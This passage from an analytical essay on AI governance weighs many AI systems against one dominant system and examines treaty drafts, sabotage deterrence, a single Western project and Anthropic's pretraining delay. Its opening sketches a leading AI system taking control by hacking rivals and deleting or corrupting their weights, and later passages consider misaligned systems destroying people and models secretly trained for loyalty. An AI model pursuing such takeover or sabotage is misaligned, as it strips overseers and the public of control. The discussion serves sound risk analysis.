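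The leader would also need a way to turn its advantage into control before its rivals caught up. The quickest would be to break into their computers and delete their models' weights, or introduce small errors that ruined months of training. But rivals a month behind would have nearly equal systems to guard their networks. Buying up the world's chips or persuading governments to ban competitors would probably take longer than the lead lasts. Even after a successful attack, a singleton would have to keep new developers from starting, while depending on people for electricity and repairs until robots could take over.

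Even a growing lead may not be enough, because weaker rivals can unite. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the strongest empire can beat any one neighbour, so the neighbours form an alliance. A leader 6% stronger than each of four rivals is far weaker than the four together. But a leader 20 times as strong as each is five times as strong as all four together, so an alliance would not save them.

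With several companies this close together, many systems will probably coexist, at least for a while. Good security at AI companies makes this even more likely, because it would protect them from a hostile leader. But it would also prevent a well-meaning leader from stopping a dangerous rival.

### Ten systems with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many systems than with one (a singleton). They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares human values. A singleton would then give people a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas with a large number of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. They acknowledge, though, that people might become casualties of a long war between the systems.

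Suppose that there are ten systems and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance that at least one is misaligned is:

1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 99.99999999%

Which figure matters depends on how much harm one system can do. Ten systems are much safer than one if a single aligned system can protect everyone, but almost certainly fatal if a single misaligned system can destroy everyone. Between these extremes, people might be safe only if some minimum number of the ten are aligned. The chance that at least two are aligned is 26%, still better than the 10% chance that a lone system is aligned, but the chance of at least three is only 7%. In this example, then, many systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems out of ten are enough.

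The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Leading developers use the same basic network design, similar rewards and much of the same training text, and some train their models on a rival's answers. A hidden flaw in a common method may therefore affect all ten systems. The table compares several ways their chances of being aligned could be linked, with each system's own chance held at 10%.

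| How the ten systems are linked | At least one aligned | At least one misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 65% | Almost 100% |
| There is an even chance that all ten turn out the same way, and otherwise they are independent | 38% | 95% |
| All use one method, which has a 20% chance of being sound; if it is, it works half the time, and if not, never | 20% | Almost 100% |
| All ten always turn out the same way | 10% | 90% |

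Similarity reduces the chance of having an ally much more than the chance of having an enemy. If all ten systems always turn out the same way, they are no safer than a singleton, because one draw determines how all of them turn out. Ten copies of the same weights would come close to this, though different instructions could make them behave differently.

Systems from different developers are probably partly independent of one another. Even models from one company can differ a lot, as Mythos 5 and later Claude models seemed to in AISI's simulations. Different training methods would make the systems more independent, but this would help only if the new methods were about as likely to work as the old ones.

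The ten systems would also be linked if the first one built the other nine. If it could pass on its values reliably, there would be a 10% chance that all ten were aligned and a 90% chance that none were. If it could not, as Salib argues, even an aligned system might build misaligned successors, so its concern for people would give it a reason not to build them.

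## Proposals to prevent later systems

An AI system might decline to build a successor, or it might stop rivals from appearing, but people can't count on either. People could also try to prevent later systems themselves, and if any such attempt can work, those systems are not inevitable. Governments could sign a treaty, threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or authorise only one project. A company could also hold back without waiting for a government.

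### A treaty on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the draft would also bind the countries leading in AI.

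The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times as many and training Kimi K2.5 about six times as many. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of a finished model, because developers can greatly improve a model at that stage for little money. Developers could still do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision.

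Because the treaty's members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility, where inspectors could monitor their use. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so one hidden cluster of that size would make little progress. A hundred such clusters could in principle do it in less than three weeks, though slow connections between them would make this much harder. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the world's AI chips, including those sold before the treaty. Few factories can make these chips, so sales records would show roughly how many exist.

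A limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling sixfold a year, a legal run could match GPT-5 after about 2.3 years (log 66 / log 6). If they fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would take about ten years. The draft therefore also outlaws research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, as a better way to train a model on scattered chips would. Research is much harder to police than a data centre, because a few people can test an idea on a small legal cluster, and an AI model can now do some of the work.

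A treaty also cannot recall models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inspectors might still catch people running it, since the sixteen B300 chips it fits on are together well over the limit, but they would miss people running smaller models.

A member could also leave the agreement. A country with 100,000 H100s in monitored buildings could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. By comparison, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

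### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The United States and China, which would have to lead it, have started with a much smaller step. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

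Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and says "super intelligence" instead, so despite the name, the talks are about AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one refers to an AI dialogue.

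On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods for testing advanced models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. An incident channel may keep an accident from becoming a conflict, and inspectors could use shared tests under any future treaty, but neither limits what anyone can train.

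### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang think that states may restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if a country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it against them. Since either could threaten their survival, the rivals would disable the project first, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. They use it to argue against an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which they think would typically lead to extreme escalation.

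Whether the threat works depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose a state would gain *V* from finishing the project and lose *C* if a rival wrecked it, and that the chance of the rival succeeding is *q*. Trying is a bad bet if:

q > V / (V + C)

If a state would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from being stopped, rivals have to be able to stop the project more than 90% of the time to deter it. This is awkward for the theory, because a more decisive superintelligence would give rivals more reason to attack but would also make a state willing to risk more to get it.

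Rivals would also have to notice the project in time and agree on how much progress justifies an attack. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot detect a better algorithm, and companies improve their models every few months, so no single step may seem to justify a war. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, but Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

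*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race, partly because it would force both sides to slow down. But it predicts that deterrence would only delay the most advanced systems, not stop them permanently, and warns that the threats could escalate into war. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. So the security that protects a model's weights from theft could also make deterrence more dangerous.

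### One authorised project

Some plans would merge all Western AGI development into one project, probably with close government involvement. That project could then slow down without another American company overtaking it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good, but tentatively suggests that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

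The plan would not directly restrain China, but the West might get further ahead by pooling its chips, and it could use the extra lead to pause. If a merger turned a six-month lead into a twelve-month one, the project could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. However, China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop.

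A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the best government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks that fewer groups would be able to steal the weights, but that China might try much harder to steal them.

Forethought worries most about a small group controlling the only advanced AI in the West. When several companies compete, outsiders have the expertise to spot wrongdoing, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to its makers, and customers can go elsewhere. The law could require a single project to sell access and submit to oversight, but nobody has explained convincingly what would make the project obey once it had enormous power.

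Some supporters say that centralisation is bound to happen, so governments should start early and do it well. Forethought's appendix replies to three arguments for this:

- **Cost.** Training may become too expensive for most companies, but that does not mean only one will be left. If revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two companies can share it and both make a profit. This is slightly too simple, because competition also lowers prices, so total revenue would have to start higher.
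- **A runaway lead.** A company that automates AI research might get so far ahead that rivals no longer matter. Governments could supervise it, or make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one ("effective" means adjusted for better methods). That would keep competitors close, but it would also put powerful weights in more hands.
- **National security.** Governments will want to be heavily involved, but they can do this through contracts and partnerships.

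Recent American policy fits the last reply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. He also writes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. This policy assumes that the industry will continue to exist.

Even a single project would prevent successors only if it chose not to build them, which would go against its purpose. Forethought mentions another arrangement that comes closer to prevention, in which several companies continue but each needs approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model.

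### Restraint by one company

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

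In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the AI Futures Project's computer model was two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The two numbers differ so much because most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can still test new methods, train existing models further and use those models to speed up their own research. They only go without the next model's help during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make research 5% faster than the current best model does. Getting it six weeks late would then set research back by about 5% of 42 days, or roughly two days. Researchers can also use the wait to improve the training run, which would recover some of the lost time.

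Amodei's number is still a fair measure of what Anthropic may lose by the delay. If a rival is two months behind, releasing a model six weeks late uses up most of the lead.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law that requires an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland used the same model to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

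| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
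| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A short wait for every new model delays progress more than the single six-week delay, because it also holds back later models that would speed up research far more than today's. But researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait, and Gould and Bostock note that it is only slightly behind. All these estimates come from one computer model, whose forecasts have been wrong before.

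OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a limit based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *L* is the average penalty in pretraining, perplexity is eᴸ. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this limit would help, but less than others would. A developer could manipulate the measure or improve its models outside pretraining. Improvement outside pretraining is also why Anthropic's delay has so little effect.

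Critics of Anthropic think it is doing far too little. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have used its chips for something else anyway, which outsiders can't easily tell. But the delay could be worth more than three days if Anthropic uses it well, since a thief who got the weights could remove the model's safety training.

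Restraint by one company could matter more if others copied it. Amodei says that when people turn down other companies for Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says the companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the other companies then race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

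Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a bolder experiment. One leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals did not pause too, it would resume. This limits the company's losses, but it would have to judge whether its rivals had paused, and they could hide a training run.

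Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts that the United States can make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, while governments negotiate a deal such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and expects great benefits from the technology.

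### Inevitability as a political claim

Calling a pause infeasible can help to make it so. O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay. He argues that when executives keep repeating that AGI is coming, investors fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments delay regulation for fear of holding back their own industry. The prediction then comes true partly because people believed it. Talk of an arms race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic, and each company can justify its speed by pointing to a less careful rival. He thinks the public should decide instead, for example by requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it, or by setting international limits on the most dangerous research.

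Parts of the essay are outdated. O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as speculation and notes that people have predicted human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. AI now proves famous theorems and does a growing share of AI research, so those old failures are weak evidence about current forecasts. A prediction can also be true even if the people who repeat it profit from it. But O'Sullivan says his political argument does not depend on whether AGI arrives.

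Competition between AI developers is real whatever people say about it. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview within a month, and describing the competition differently would not have stopped it. Amodei likewise starts from the fact that a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would achieve much, but it does not rule out a joint pause, because the same companies would be agreeing to it.

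How much beliefs matter depends on what each developer would gain by defecting. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 10, a race at 4, and pausing alone at 0, and that racing while the other pauses is worth 8. If *p* is the chance that the other company pauses, pausing is the better choice when:

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

This is true if *p* is more than two-thirds. If each company puts *p* at 50%, both will race, although both would have preferred to pause. In this situation, telling everyone that the race is inevitable does harm.

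Now suppose racing while the other pauses is worth 12. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust is not enough. A penalty of more than 4 for racing would make pausing the better choice in every case, if inspectors could catch whoever broke the agreement. Amodei's call for legislation that would bind every American developer suggests he doesn't think trust is enough either.
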